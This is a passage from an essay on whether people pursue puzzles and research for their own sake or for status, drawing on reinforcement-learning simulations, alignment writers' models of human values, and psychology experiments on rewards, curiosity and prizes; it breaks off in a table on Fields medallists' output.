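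This account is strong, but it combines a claim about the past with one about the present. The first is that minds like hers spread because they impressed people. Even if true, this doesn't reveal her aims, just as the evolution of taste doesn't reveal the aims of someone eating a cookie. The second claim is that something in her still adjusts her interests to what will impress others. That would make her a status seeker, perhaps unwittingly, and it needs separate evidence, such as a loss of interest when there is nobody to impress.

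A signalling theorist might reply that people who solve puzzles in private are misapplying an instinct for display, which evolved when there was nearly always an audience. That may well be right, but it still implies that they aren't seeking an audience, since the instinct keeps them working when they expect none.

### Searching for the best reward

It may seem odd that natural selection should favour a liking for the means, when it could favour a desire for the end and enough intelligence to work out the means. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with simulated agents. They distinguished an agent's fitness from its reward. Fitness was the amount of food it ate over its whole life, standing in for reproductive success. Reward was the number that the agent learned to maximize. The researchers then looked for the reward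 function that led to the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent's life in a randomly chosen environment, where it learns from reward function r, and F(h) is the agent's fitness over that life. An obvious candidate for r is a function that rewards only eating.

The first environment was a grid of 36 squares divided by barriers into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes stayed in place during an agent's life but were in different corners for different agents. A closed box contained food. After opening it, the agent had one time step to eat the food before it was gone. The open box then had a 10% chance of closing at each step.

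In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. The table compares the best one they found with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten or was hungry.

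| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best eating-only reward | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best eating-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
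| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only at the moment after the agent opens it, so the third and fourth rows give the reward for opening a box. With food available throughout, the best reward function made this reward positive, although opening a box does not itself feed the agent. With food delayed, the reward was negative, but less so than in the other hungry states. That difference was enough to make agents spend the first half of their lives, when there was no food, running between the boxes and opening them, so they already knew how to reach and open the boxes when food arrived.

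Agents rewarded for opening boxes as well as for eating also fed more efficiently. Agents with the eating-only reward tended to wait beside one box until it closed, which took ten steps on average, though walking to the other box took fewer. But some reward functions overdid the reward for opening, producing agents that kept both boxes open even more of the time and didn't stop to eat.

The second environment was a smaller grid with three dead-end corridors, in which a simulated bird looked for worms. There was one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and whenever the bird ate it another appeared at the end of a different one. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the same square, and it planned its moves without taking account of where it had already looked. Its reward for each action was

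a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that square. The second term works like boredom. Repeating an action straight away earns nothing from it, but an action the bird last took ten steps ago earns 0.9b.

With a reward for eating alone (a = 1, b = 0), the bird ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. It came to expect food where it had found food before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward found gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating (a = 0.147, b = 0.989), and with it the bird ate about 409.

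Rewarding the means helped because the agents had limits. According to Singh and colleagues, an agent in the world of boxes that lived long enough and learned well enough could do as well with a reward only for eating. The other rewards made up for the agent's short life in that world, and for the bird's inability to keep track of its search in the corridors. The researchers saw opening boxes as a means to food, but it was an end for the agent because it had its own reward. An agent whose boxes were empty for 10,000 steps could not have been opening them in the hope of food it had never found. We know the right answer to this removal test because the researchers wrote the reward function.

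The search could only find rewards for things the researchers had included. Neither environment contained other agents, so the search could not have found a reward for status. The simulations show that selection can favour a taste for exploring in creatures that can't foresee where it leads. They don't establish whether human curiosity arose that way, though Singh and colleagues cite evidence that exploration is rewarding from the start. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food or comfort, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

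Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp computational line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Sex contributes more directly to reproductive success than childhood play does, but both only make success more likely. Barto, Singh and Lewis also describe a continuum in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. Curiosity and the desire for status would both fall along it.

### Praise and cached value

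People can also pick up motives within their own lives. In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for his idea that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A man who went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea when he no longer needs the money, and a good workman may work carefully even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it.

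Allport described the result better than he explained it. One possible mechanism is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate of how good each state is and corrects it based on what happens next.

Suppose a girl takes every puzzle she solves to her teacher, whose praise has a reward of 10. Solving has no reward of its own. After each puzzle she updates V, her estimate of how good it is to have just solved one:

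V ← V + 0.1 × (r + 0.9 × V′ − V)

Here r is the reward for the solved state itself and V′ is the value of what comes next. With a learning rate of 0.1, she moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards what she has just experienced. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as an immediate one. If r = 0 and praise is worth 10, her estimate climbs towards 0.9 × 10 = 9.

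That 9 is a cached value, which she can use without thinking about her teacher. The value also spreads to earlier steps. Having the key idea, one step before the solution, comes to be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the work itself becomes attractive.

Then the teacher leaves, and nobody else is interested. Each solution now leads to an outcome worth 0, so her estimate falls by a tenth each time, from 9 to 8.1 after one unpraised solution and to about 3.1 after ten (9 × 0.9¹⁰). Another kind of learner keeps a model of what leads to what and recalculates from it every time. As soon as she knows that the praise has stopped, she gets 0.9 × 0 = 0 and stops working, like the driver who hears on the radio that there is no chocolate.

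Nobody can talk the girl out of her cached value, V, because she corrects it only by solving puzzles. If she gives up puzzles for twenty years, V will still be whatever it was when she stopped. Suppose an evening walk is worth 4 to her. After her teacher leaves, she will do eight more puzzles, lowering V to 3.9, and then go for walks instead. V will stay at 3.9 until something makes the walks less appealing.

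She still solves puzzles after the praise ends, but by the definitions used so far, solving has not become an end for her, because its own reward is 0 throughout. If she keeps at it, she will eventually lose interest. Something similar happens with what psychologists call secondary reinforcers, such as a sound that an animal has learned to associate with food. According to Singh and colleagues, these lose their effect unless they often come with the food again. So caching could explain why someone goes on with puzzles for a while after the praise ends, but a lifelong attachment like that of Mill's miser seems to need a further explanation.

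The girl's attachment could last if solving had a small reward of its own. If this reward is 1, her estimate reaches 1 + 9 = 10 while the praise continues.

| Unpraised solutions | Cached value, solving has no reward | Cached value, solving has a reward of 1 | Recalculated value, solving has no reward | Recalculated value, solving has a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, before she knows the praise has ended | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
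| 1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 1 |

With this reward, her estimate never falls below 1, and she will keep solving puzzles whenever she has nothing better to do. Praise made up nine-tenths of the value, but solving was an end for her all along. The praise may even have led her to discover that. If beginners find puzzles frustrating and only enjoy them once they have some skill, she would have given up early without her teacher. She might say that she used to do puzzles for praise and now does them for their own sake. That would be true, but she would have discovered an end while pursuing praise, not turned a means into an end.

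Distinguishing a cached value from a small reward takes many unpraised solutions. After ten, the estimates are 3.1 and 4.1, and both solvers are still keen. The difference is obvious after fifty, which would take 25 years for a mathematician who finishes two results a year.

The small reward could be a faint pleasure in imagining what her teacher would have said, rather than interest in the puzzle.

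### Three accounts of a number theorist

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have proposed several accounts of where human values come from. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines an agent with two parts. The "master" represents the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act for itself, but it can give pleasure or pain to the "slave", which represents the conscious mind, and it can change the slave's terminal values. For example, it might make the slave obsessed with number theory to gain status as a mathematician. The slave then honestly reports an interest in mathematics for its own sake. Later it might suddenly decide that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy, unaware that the master has found a better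 route to status and power.

Whether number theory is a terminal goal in this model depends on what we count as the agent. It is one of the ends of the conscious part, the slave, but if we count master and slave together as one agent, the interest in number theory looks like a subroutine serving the master's ends. Dai sees reasons for and against treating the slave alone as the agent. Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, but the slave's values are unstable, so the goals we attributed to it would depend on when we looked.

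Dai offers this as a toy model, and several commenters thought mathematics was a poor example for it. One objected that far too few people gain status from mathematics to account for all the talent that goes into it. Another suggested that people generally tend to become obsessed with whatever their society encourages, because societies need members who are skilled at many different tasks. An obsession with number theory could then be a misfiring of this tendency, without any master planning it. The same commenter doubted that the unconscious mind allocates pain and pleasure so strategically, arguing that if it could withhold pain whenever that served its purposes, torture would not hurt.

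Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, holds that when a reward arrives, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. These gradually develop into "shards", dispositions that influence decisions in similar situations. The theory doesn't assume a hidden planner. A reward's effect therefore depends on what the person was thinking about when it came. A teacher's praise will make a girl more inclined to get engrossed in things like the dominoes if she was engrossed in them beforehand, but keener to please if she was picturing the teacher's reaction. An interest that formed while someone was engrossed in the activity could survive even if they stopped wanting praise. Turner says he learned mathematics because he wanted to be like Yudkowsky, and people praised him for it online. He believes that this gradually made him care more about respect and less about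 succeeding at his research.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models human motivation, argued in 2025 that approval is itself an innate reward. It feels good when a person we like or admire thinks well of us, and imagining this gives us a weaker version of the same reward. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine such approval thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he gets an urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. Because we often imagine how other people see us, he argues, the desires our friends and idols would admire come to feel like our own. This could explain why a mathematician sincerely regards her love of number theory as part of who she is. The explanation doesn't require the instinct for self-deception that evolutionary psychologists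 tend to propose, which Byrnes finds implausible as neuroscience.

Byrnes thinks approval and curiosity are two of many innate rewards. In his view, a person wants to do something either because an innate reward still regularly follows it within a second or so, or because they are consciously thinking of what it will lead to. If he is right, a mathematician who isn't thinking about her career must be getting some reward while she works. That could be the satisfaction of finding things out, or brief moments of imagined approval.

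These accounts differ on what should happen when a fifty-year-old number theorist learns that her field has gone out of fashion. On Dai's model, she should be drawn to something more prestigious, perhaps before anyone has neglected her work. If her interest is a shard that grew from absorption in the problems, it should weaken only if the work itself stops being rewarding. On Byrnes's account, the outcome depends on whose approval she imagines. If the two people she most admires still love number theory, she may go on loving it too, even if her standing with everyone else has collapsed.

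Researchers could also give children equal praise for solving puzzles, ask them at intervals what they are thinking about, and compare who continues when the praise stops. Shard theory suggests that children who were thinking about the puzzle will be more likely to continue. In Dai's model, what they were thinking about should make no difference, provided that puzzles offer all the children the same prospects.

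All three accounts are flexible enough to fit some results that seem to count against them. For example, Dai's master might be slow to notice that fashions have changed, and the theorist's shard might be weaker than it looked. Imagined approval is especially hard to rule out, because a promise of anonymity doesn't remove an imagined audience. But an experimenter might be able to change that audience's opinion. Suppose the woman with the dominoes learns that the person she most admires thinks the puzzle is silly. If she has been working for imagined approval, she should enjoy the puzzle much less, but if she just wants to know whether the dominoes fit, she should go back to it. The experimenter would have to wait until the woman had formed her own opinion of the puzzle, because otherwise she might reasonably trust the person she admires that the answer is dull.

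## Controlled experiments on puzzles, curiosity and status

Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have given puzzle solvers food, money and praise, or withheld them. These rewards are easier to control than an imagined audience, which an experimenter can't easily take away.

### Monkeys with nothing to gain

In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover, and there was nothing underneath. Four monkeys had the assembled puzzle in their cages for twelve days, while another four had the same parts unassembled. When the researchers tested all eight, the monkeys that had lived with the assembled puzzle were much better at opening it, though nobody had rewarded them with food.

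Opening the puzzle had no practical use in the experiment. The monkeys probably weren't just curious about what was under the cover, because they kept opening a puzzle they had already opened many times. The remaining explanation is that they got some enjoyment from handling it, although caged monkeys have little else to do.

A sceptic could say that opening things had acquired a cached value because laboratory monkeys have often found food by moving objects. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) grant that one can always credit an animal's exploring to some unnoticed earlier reward, but they don't find that explanation satisfactory. A cached value should also fade as the monkey keeps finding nothing, and twelve days was plenty of time for that.

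Harlow found something odder when he added food. The monkeys' performance seemed to get worse.

### Paying people to solve puzzles

Edward Deci tested whether money would have a similar effect on people in his doctoral research, published as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). He gave 24 students the Soma puzzle, which has seven pieces that fit together to match various drawings. Each student came for three sessions on different days. Partway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse and left for eight minutes, telling the student to do whatever they liked. The room had magazines and more puzzles in it, and Deci secretly timed how long the student spent on the puzzles.

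In the second session, one group could earn a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, Deci told them that the money had run out. If pay simply adds to interest, the paid students' motivation should have returned to its original level once the pay stopped. Deci predicted that it would fall below that level.

According to Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a summary on a company website, both groups spent three and a half to four of the eight minutes on the puzzles in the first session. The paid group spent about five minutes in the second session, perhaps because they were practising for another paid puzzle, and about three in the last, slightly less than at the start.

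This is weak evidence. The result was only marginally significant, and accounts disagree about how the unpaid students behaved. Ryan and colleagues report that the unpaid students' time fell by less than the paid group's, while Zviran reports that it held steady or rose slightly. Students may also have felt they should keep performing, because the free period came in the middle of a session. Even Ryan and colleagues, whose school of psychology grew out of Deci's work, write that the paper "would very likely not be published" today.

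Deci also ran a field experiment with two teams of four headline writers on a college newspaper. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, its speed hardly improved, while the unpaid team kept getting faster. But with only two teams, any other difference between them could explain the result.

In a third experiment, Deci repeated the puzzle study with praise instead of money. Students who heard that they had done very well kept up their interest over the sessions, while the unpraised group's interest declined. He concluded that people lose interest when a reward makes them feel controlled, but not when it shows them that they are competent. He and Richard Ryan developed this into cognitive evaluation theory.

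Later experiments gave the theory better support. In 1972 Deci found that paying students just for turning up did not reduce their interest, which suggests that receiving money isn't itself the problem. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied nursery school children who already liked drawing. The researchers promised some of them a "good player award" for drawing. Days later, these children spent less of their free time drawing than children who had received no award. The same award had no such effect on children who received it as a surprise and so had not drawn in order to get it.

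### How large the effect is

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) summarize their 1999 meta-analysis of 128 of these experiments. They included only tasks that people found at least moderately interesting, and only measurements taken after the reward had ended.

They report each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the typical spread within a group. A negative *d* means the rewarded group showed less interest afterwards. If *d* is −0.40 and the times follow a bell curve, the average rewarded participant spends less free time on the task than about 66% of the unrewarded ones.

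A later doctoral dissertation, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, reached similar figures for free time. The table compares them.

| Reward | 1999 meta-analysis, free time | 1999 meta-analysis, stated interest | Later dissertation, free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tangible rewards | −0.34 | −0.07 | −0.39 |
| Unexpected | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
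| Not tied to the task | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| For finishing it | −0.44 | −0.17 | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.24 |

(The abstract of the 1999 paper gives −0.36 for finishing a task, where the 2001 summary has −0.44.)

Among children, the undermining effect was at least as strong a week or more after the rewards ended as it was immediately afterwards, so it doesn't seem to be brief resentment at losing them. It also depended on the task being interesting to begin with. In 11 experiments that included both interesting and dull tasks, tangible rewards reduced the free time spent on the interesting ones (effect size −0.68) but had no significant effect on the dull ones.

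In 1994, by contrast, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found no overall harm from rewards in a meta-analysis of about 100 studies, and they told teachers there was no reason to avoid rewards. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they maintained that the one negative effect occurs in a narrow set of conditions that are easy to avoid.

Deci and colleagues replied that their critics had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, included measurements taken while people were still earning rewards, and excluded about 20% of the results as outliers, whereas Deci and colleagues had excluded about 4%. They also objected to some of the control groups. In one study that Cameron and Pierce used, the experimenter had avoided eye contact with the unrewarded children and ignored their attempts to interact, so it was not surprising that those children later showed little interest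 in the task.

Most of these criticisms seem fair, but the two sides differ less than their titles suggest. In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) agreed that tangible rewards can reduce interest in an enjoyable task when the rewards are expected and only loosely tied to performance, as when a nursery school child draws for a certificate. They disagreed with the other side about rewards for doing well, which in their analysis did no harm and sometimes helped.

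Deci and colleagues found the largest effect, −0.88, when rewards depended on good performance and some participants got less than the maximum. They see this as a serious warning, since most real prizes leave many people with nothing. But the comparison groups in those six studies had received no feedback, while the losers had both worked for a reward and learned that they did badly. In three other studies, the comparison group received the same bad news without any reward, and the effect was −0.03. Three studies are few, but they suggest that discouragement accounts for much of the −0.88.

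Both groups had theories to defend. Ryan and colleagues write that all but one of the meta-analyses support cognitive evaluation theory, though Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, attribute four meta-analyses to Cameron's group alone. The dissertation, a useful later check, supports the claim that rewarding an activity makes people do it less in their free time, but it found no compelling evidence that rewards generally raise or lower people's stated interest.

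### What the payment changes

What people do in the experiments differs from what they say, and this affects how to interpret the results. Questionnaires may be too crude to detect a loss of interest. But someone might still like a puzzle and feel foolish doing it for nothing after being paid a dollar for it. The money would then have changed her idea of a fair exchange without changing how much she enjoys the puzzle.

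An experiment by Murayama and colleagues (2010), which Ryan and colleagues describe, gives some reason to think that enjoyment changes too. Participants played a stopwatch game in a brain scanner. Half knew that they would earn money for succeeding, while the others received a similar sum afterwards as a surprise. Everyone then played again without pay. Those who had played for money spent less free time on the game, and success in the unpaid session produced less activity in brain areas that respond to rewards. Both groups had received money, so receiving it can't explain the difference. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of enjoyment, but feeling foolish alone would probably not weaken the response to winning in a session where everyone had to play.

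The simple model of learning from praise doesn't predict this. If money worked like the teacher's praise, people who had been paid would be keener than the others for a while, then equally keen, but never less keen. Payment must therefore do something else as well, such as making the solving itself less rewarding. Praise fits the model better, since people who receive it tend to go on longer afterwards.

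The fact that praise keeps solvers going does not show that they are after approval. A student who worked only for praise, and knew no more was coming, should have gone back to the magazines, though she might have been hoping for more or imagining it. The effect of praise also varied with the conditions. It increased free-time activity among college students (0.43) but not significantly among children (0.11), and in a handful of studies it reduced interest when the experimenter delivered it in a controlling way (−0.44). If people simply wanted approval, even controlling praise should have increased their interest somewhat.

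The undermining effect doesn't show that the puzzle was only a means either. According to cognitive evaluation theory, people need to feel competent and self-directed to stay interested. But these feelings may be only a condition of enjoying the puzzle, rather than the goal of working on it, just as Hume's gambler needs stakes to enjoy the game.

Rewards may also help start an interest. Bardach (2025) argues that people motivated by extrinsic rewards can come to be motivated by intrinsic ones, but that incentives may interfere once people are learning for its own sake. The laboratory studies can't show how often this shift happens over years. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all of them used simple tasks, such as puzzles or drawing, which participants often liked from the start.

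### Paying for answers

Free-choice time can't separate wanting the answer from enjoying the work, but experiments on curiosity remove the work and leave only the answer.

In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), Kang, Hsu, Krajbich and colleagues showed trivia questions to students at the California Institute of Technology and asked how curious they were about each answer. Some students had 25 tokens to spend on answers to 50 questions, at one token each. Others could wait up to 25 seconds for an answer or skip to the next question. Students in both groups were more likely to spend a token or wait when they were more curious about the answer. They tended to be most curious when they had a guess but weren't sure of it, and less curious when they had no idea or were nearly certain. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible.

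The tokens were worth nothing outside the experiment, so spending one shows only which answers a student preferred. Waiting for an answer is slightly better evidence that a student valued it, but the students had already agreed to spend the time in a laboratory.

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger at the risk of electric shocks*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed participants videos of magic tricks and asked them to rate how much they wanted to know the secret. Participants then saw a wheel showing their chances of winning the explanation or getting an electric shock, and decided whether to gamble. They gambled more often when they were more curious and less often when a shock was more likely. They made similar choices when the prize was food, and both kinds of decision involved activity in the striatum, a brain region associated with reward. Animals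 seem to make comparable trade-offs. Ryan and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1930 in which animals endured pain, or went without food and water, for a chance to explore.

People most likely risk an electric shock to learn a magic secret or a trivia answer because they sometimes want an answer for its own sake. The secret might be useful at a party, and trivia can win a pub quiz, but these uses seem too minor to explain taking the risk. Similar brain activity for food and secrets doesn't by itself establish that people want answers for their own sake, because the striatum also responds to money, which is useful mainly for what it buys.

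Participants in these experiments were willing to suffer for an explanation from someone else, and none of them had to work out the answer themselves. The same kind of curiosity would lead the woman with the dominoes to look up the answer on her phone, which she doesn't want to do. The experiments therefore support one of the six candidates, the wish to understand, but provide almost no evidence about the wish to solve a problem oneself.

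Metcalfe, Kennedy-Pyers and Vuorre (2021) came closer to testing that wish in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*. They let people ask for the answer to a trivia question at any time. In three experiments, curious people waited longer to ask, and they often asked for a hint when they could have had the whole answer. If they had only wanted to know the answer, they should have asked sooner, so it seems that they wanted to find it themselves.

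Even so, remembering a capital city is not much like proving a theorem. Someone may hold off looking at the answer because she feels she is about to remember the name, and we can't tell from her use of hints whether she enjoys searching her memory or wants credit for succeeding. Researchers could test this more directly by giving people real puzzles, keeping the answer and a series of hints available throughout, and promising that nobody would ever learn who had used them.

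### Earning more than one can eat

Persistence can be a misleading sign of interest, although these experiments mostly treat it as one. In *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang, Cai and Zhang, 2013), participants had five minutes in which they could listen to pleasant music or press a key to hear unpleasant noise that earned them chocolates. They could eat the chocolates during the next five minutes but could not take any away. Participants who got a chocolate for every 20 bursts of noise earned about 11 on average and ate about four.

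After the first few chocolates, further work had no use. Hsee and colleagues attribute the extra work to what they call mindless accumulation, in which people tend to work until they are tired, without asking whether they have enough. The removal test would instead imply that the participants who carried on wanted chocolates, or earning them, for their own sake. Working until tired is often sensible outside the laboratory, where most of us can't be sure how much we will need and can save what is left over. Participants were happier when the researchers limited their earnings.

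The same could be true of someone who publishes her sixtieth paper on a topic that stopped interesting her at the twentieth. She keeps pursuing a means after achieving its end, though she doesn't want the means for its own sake. Reminding her of the work's purpose might distinguish her from a colleague who loves the work. If we asked the chocolate earners halfway through how many more they meant to eat, many would presumably stop earning them. A solver reminded that the answer has no use can happily carry on, because she knew that when she started.

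Some participants may have treated the number of chocolates as a score. If so, they were playing a game in Suits's sense, and leaving chocolates uneaten was not a mistake.

### Goals that people make up

Children readily take on pointless difficulties when they play. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz gave four- and five-year-olds tasks such as fetching or searching for an object. The children were efficient when they had a practical reason to get the object, but went to unnecessary trouble when they were playing. The same child could do it either way, so the children weren't inefficient because they failed to see the easier route. Children this young are also less likely than a mathematician to be thinking about their reputation, though they may have been trying to please the experimenter.

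*In Praise of Folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) argues that people are unusual in how freely they adopt arbitrary goals, and that this may be useful. A goal narrows down what to think about, and someone working towards a silly one can have ideas she would not have had otherwise. Like the evolutionary explanations of curiosity, this is an explanation of why the habit exists, but a child hopping along a winding path isn't doing it in the hope of having useful ideas.

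In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Guy Davidson and colleagues studied what such goals look like by asking people to invent games in a simulated room containing balls, blocks and other objects. They translated 98 of the games into short computer programs that score what a player does. For example, a program could score a player for throwing balls into a bin from across the room. The program defines what counts as success, and its score serves as a reward. The researchers also built a model that generates new games, which people often judged to be much like human ones.

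In these terms, the domino puzzle is a program that awards a point for covering the board or proving that it can't be covered. Such a program is easy to write for almost any mathematical problem, including the dull ones. Davidson's work doesn't explain why a person who could adopt any of these goals would devote ten years to one of them. The people who invented the games only had to think of something to do with the objects in front of them.

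### Giving up money for rank

Status is harder to isolate, because respect usually brings other benefits. In *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004), Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler had people play a contest where trying harder to win meant giving up expected earnings. In one version, the winner also received a visible sign of having won and applause from the other players. Neither was worth any money, but players gave up more expected earnings in that version. The researchers concluded that people value status in itself and will trade material gain for it.

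One objection is that the players may have been trading one useful thing for another. Status, like money, is useful for almost everything, so people should pay for it if they expect it to bring them more than the money would. People also give up status for money, such as by taking a well-paid job that their friends look down on, and nobody concludes from this that money is a terminal value.

Paying for status is still some evidence, and we can say roughly how much. Suppose that someone who wants status for its own sake has an 80% chance of paying for it, and someone who wants it only for its uses has a 50% chance. Observing a payment then multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is very little. The Huberman experiment should do better than that, because a round of applause in a laboratory has few uses. If only 10% of people who care about the uses would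 pay for it, the odds rise by a factor of 8. (These percentages are made up, and the argument depends on how useless the recognition seemed to the players. If they were classmates who would meet again the next day, it may not have seemed useless at all.)

Even a factor of 8 is evidence only against deliberate calculation. Someone who has learned over her lifetime that winners get invited to things may have a cached value for winning, which would still influence her in a laboratory where no invitations will follow. To test for this, an experimenter could have people play the game many times among strangers and see whether they pay less for applause as they learn that it leads to nothing else. Their offers should decline if they wanted applause only out of habit, but might settle above zero if they wanted it for itself. A decline could also mean that they got bored with applause.

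Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed a much wider body of evidence. On their account, people grant status to those they think can help them reach their goals. They count a motive as fundamental only if it affects long-term well-being, drives a wide range of behaviour, is found in all kinds of people, and does not derive from another motive. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four conditions.

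Much of their evidence links respect to happiness. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status within their group reported well-being that was, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher. When business students graduated and joined new groups, those who gained status became happier and those who lost it became less happy. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than meeting their other social needs or their need for mastery did.

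The condition that a motive must not derive from another is the closest to a test of whether status is a terminal value. Anderson and colleagues mainly test one alternative, that people want status because they need to belong. They find that status still predicts well-being after allowing for how accepted people feel, which is good evidence that people don't want respect only to be liked. But people might still want respect for its other benefits. The review lists influence over decisions and better access to scarce resources among the rewards of high status, and either could make people happier.

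One of the experiments it describes avoids part of this problem. People imagined talking to someone with either much more or much less respect and influence than usual, and those who felt higher in status afterward reported greater well-being. They can't have gained any resources by imagining a conversation, so the feeling of status seems to be pleasant in itself, although it may be pleasant because it normally signals that good things are coming. Even if something makes people happier, they may not want it for its own sake. Sleep makes people happier too, and many want it mostly to get through the next day.

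Psychologists disagree about whether status is a fundamental motive. Anderson and colleagues note that several prominent lists of such motives leave it out, including Deci and Ryan's. They reply that studies finding little benefit from "extrinsic" goals usually group status with wealth, power and good looks, which may hide an effect of status alone. This objection seems reasonable. But being fundamental in their sense is not quite sufficient for being a terminal value. It isn't necessary either, since a number theorist could want a proof for its own sake even if hardly anyone else did.

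If people do want respect for its own sake, how they seek it will depend on the group they belong to. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1954 study by Shepard of a university research group in which members' standing depended mainly on technical skill and had nothing to do with income. In such a group, people who want respect and people who want only the solutions both have good reason to work on hard problems. The laboratory experiments have mostly separated these motives, by offering either applause for winning an uninteresting contest or a secret that would impress nobody. We therefore can't tell from them which motive matters more to someone who could satisfy both by proving the same theorem.

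## Career records and surveys of scientists and puzzle solvers

Scientists sometimes give up part of their salary or spend decades on one subject, while volunteers in a laboratory give up a few minutes or a few tokens. Scientists' job offers, publications and quarrels also leave a record. But nobody controls the conditions of a scientist's career, so a change in her standing usually changes her income and freedom as well.

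### Lower pay for scientific freedom

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked whether researchers accept lower salaries from employers who let them take part in science, for instance by publishing their results. Comparing salaries across jobs can mislead, because both kinds of employer offer more to able scientists. Suppose a firm that allows publication offers a brilliant biologist $90,000, while a secretive firm offers her $100,000 and an average biologist $80,000. If the brilliant biologist joins the open firm and the average one joins the secretive firm, the freedom to publish appears to raise pay by $10,000, even though the brilliant biologist gave up $10,000 to have it.

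Stern avoided this mistake by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and comparing each person's offers with one another. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay. This was still true when he left out university jobs, so the difference isn't just that universities pay less than companies. But the pattern depended on comparing offers made to the same person, as the example would suggest.

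This is good evidence that many of the biologists wanted something besides a high salary, but it doesn't show what they wanted, because the right to publish is useful for several purposes. A curious biologist can publish to discuss her questions with people who understand them. One who wants respect needs to publish so that her colleagues can see her work. One who hopes to return to a university needs publications to get a job there, so she may accept a lower salary now as an investment in her career.

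An employer could separate curiosity from the desire for recognition by offering a biologist two jobs. In the first, she could choose her own problems but would have to keep the results secret. In the second, she could publish her work, but the company would choose the problems. She should be willing to give up more pay for the first job if she is mainly curious, and for the second if she mainly wants recognition.

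### After the Fields Medal

Every four years, the International Congress of Mathematicians awards the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, to up to four people under 40. Winning gives a mathematician almost as much status as the profession has to offer. If she was working only for status, she then has less reason to go on, just as she would if her chance of status were taken away, as in the removal test.

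Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 "contenders", mathematicians who had won other major prizes and whose early work was heavily cited, but who never won the medal. The comparison is reasonable because luck greatly affects who wins. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age limit for the 2002 medals by about three weeks, and would almost certainly have won one otherwise, according to his New York Times obituary.

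While they were eligible for the medal, both groups published three or four papers a year. Afterwards the contenders kept publishing at about the same rate, but the medallists published less. The table shows how the medallists changed relative to the contenders.

| Measure | Change after the medal, relative to contenders |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | About 1.4 fewer |
| Papers per year, leaving out years with none | 24% fewer |
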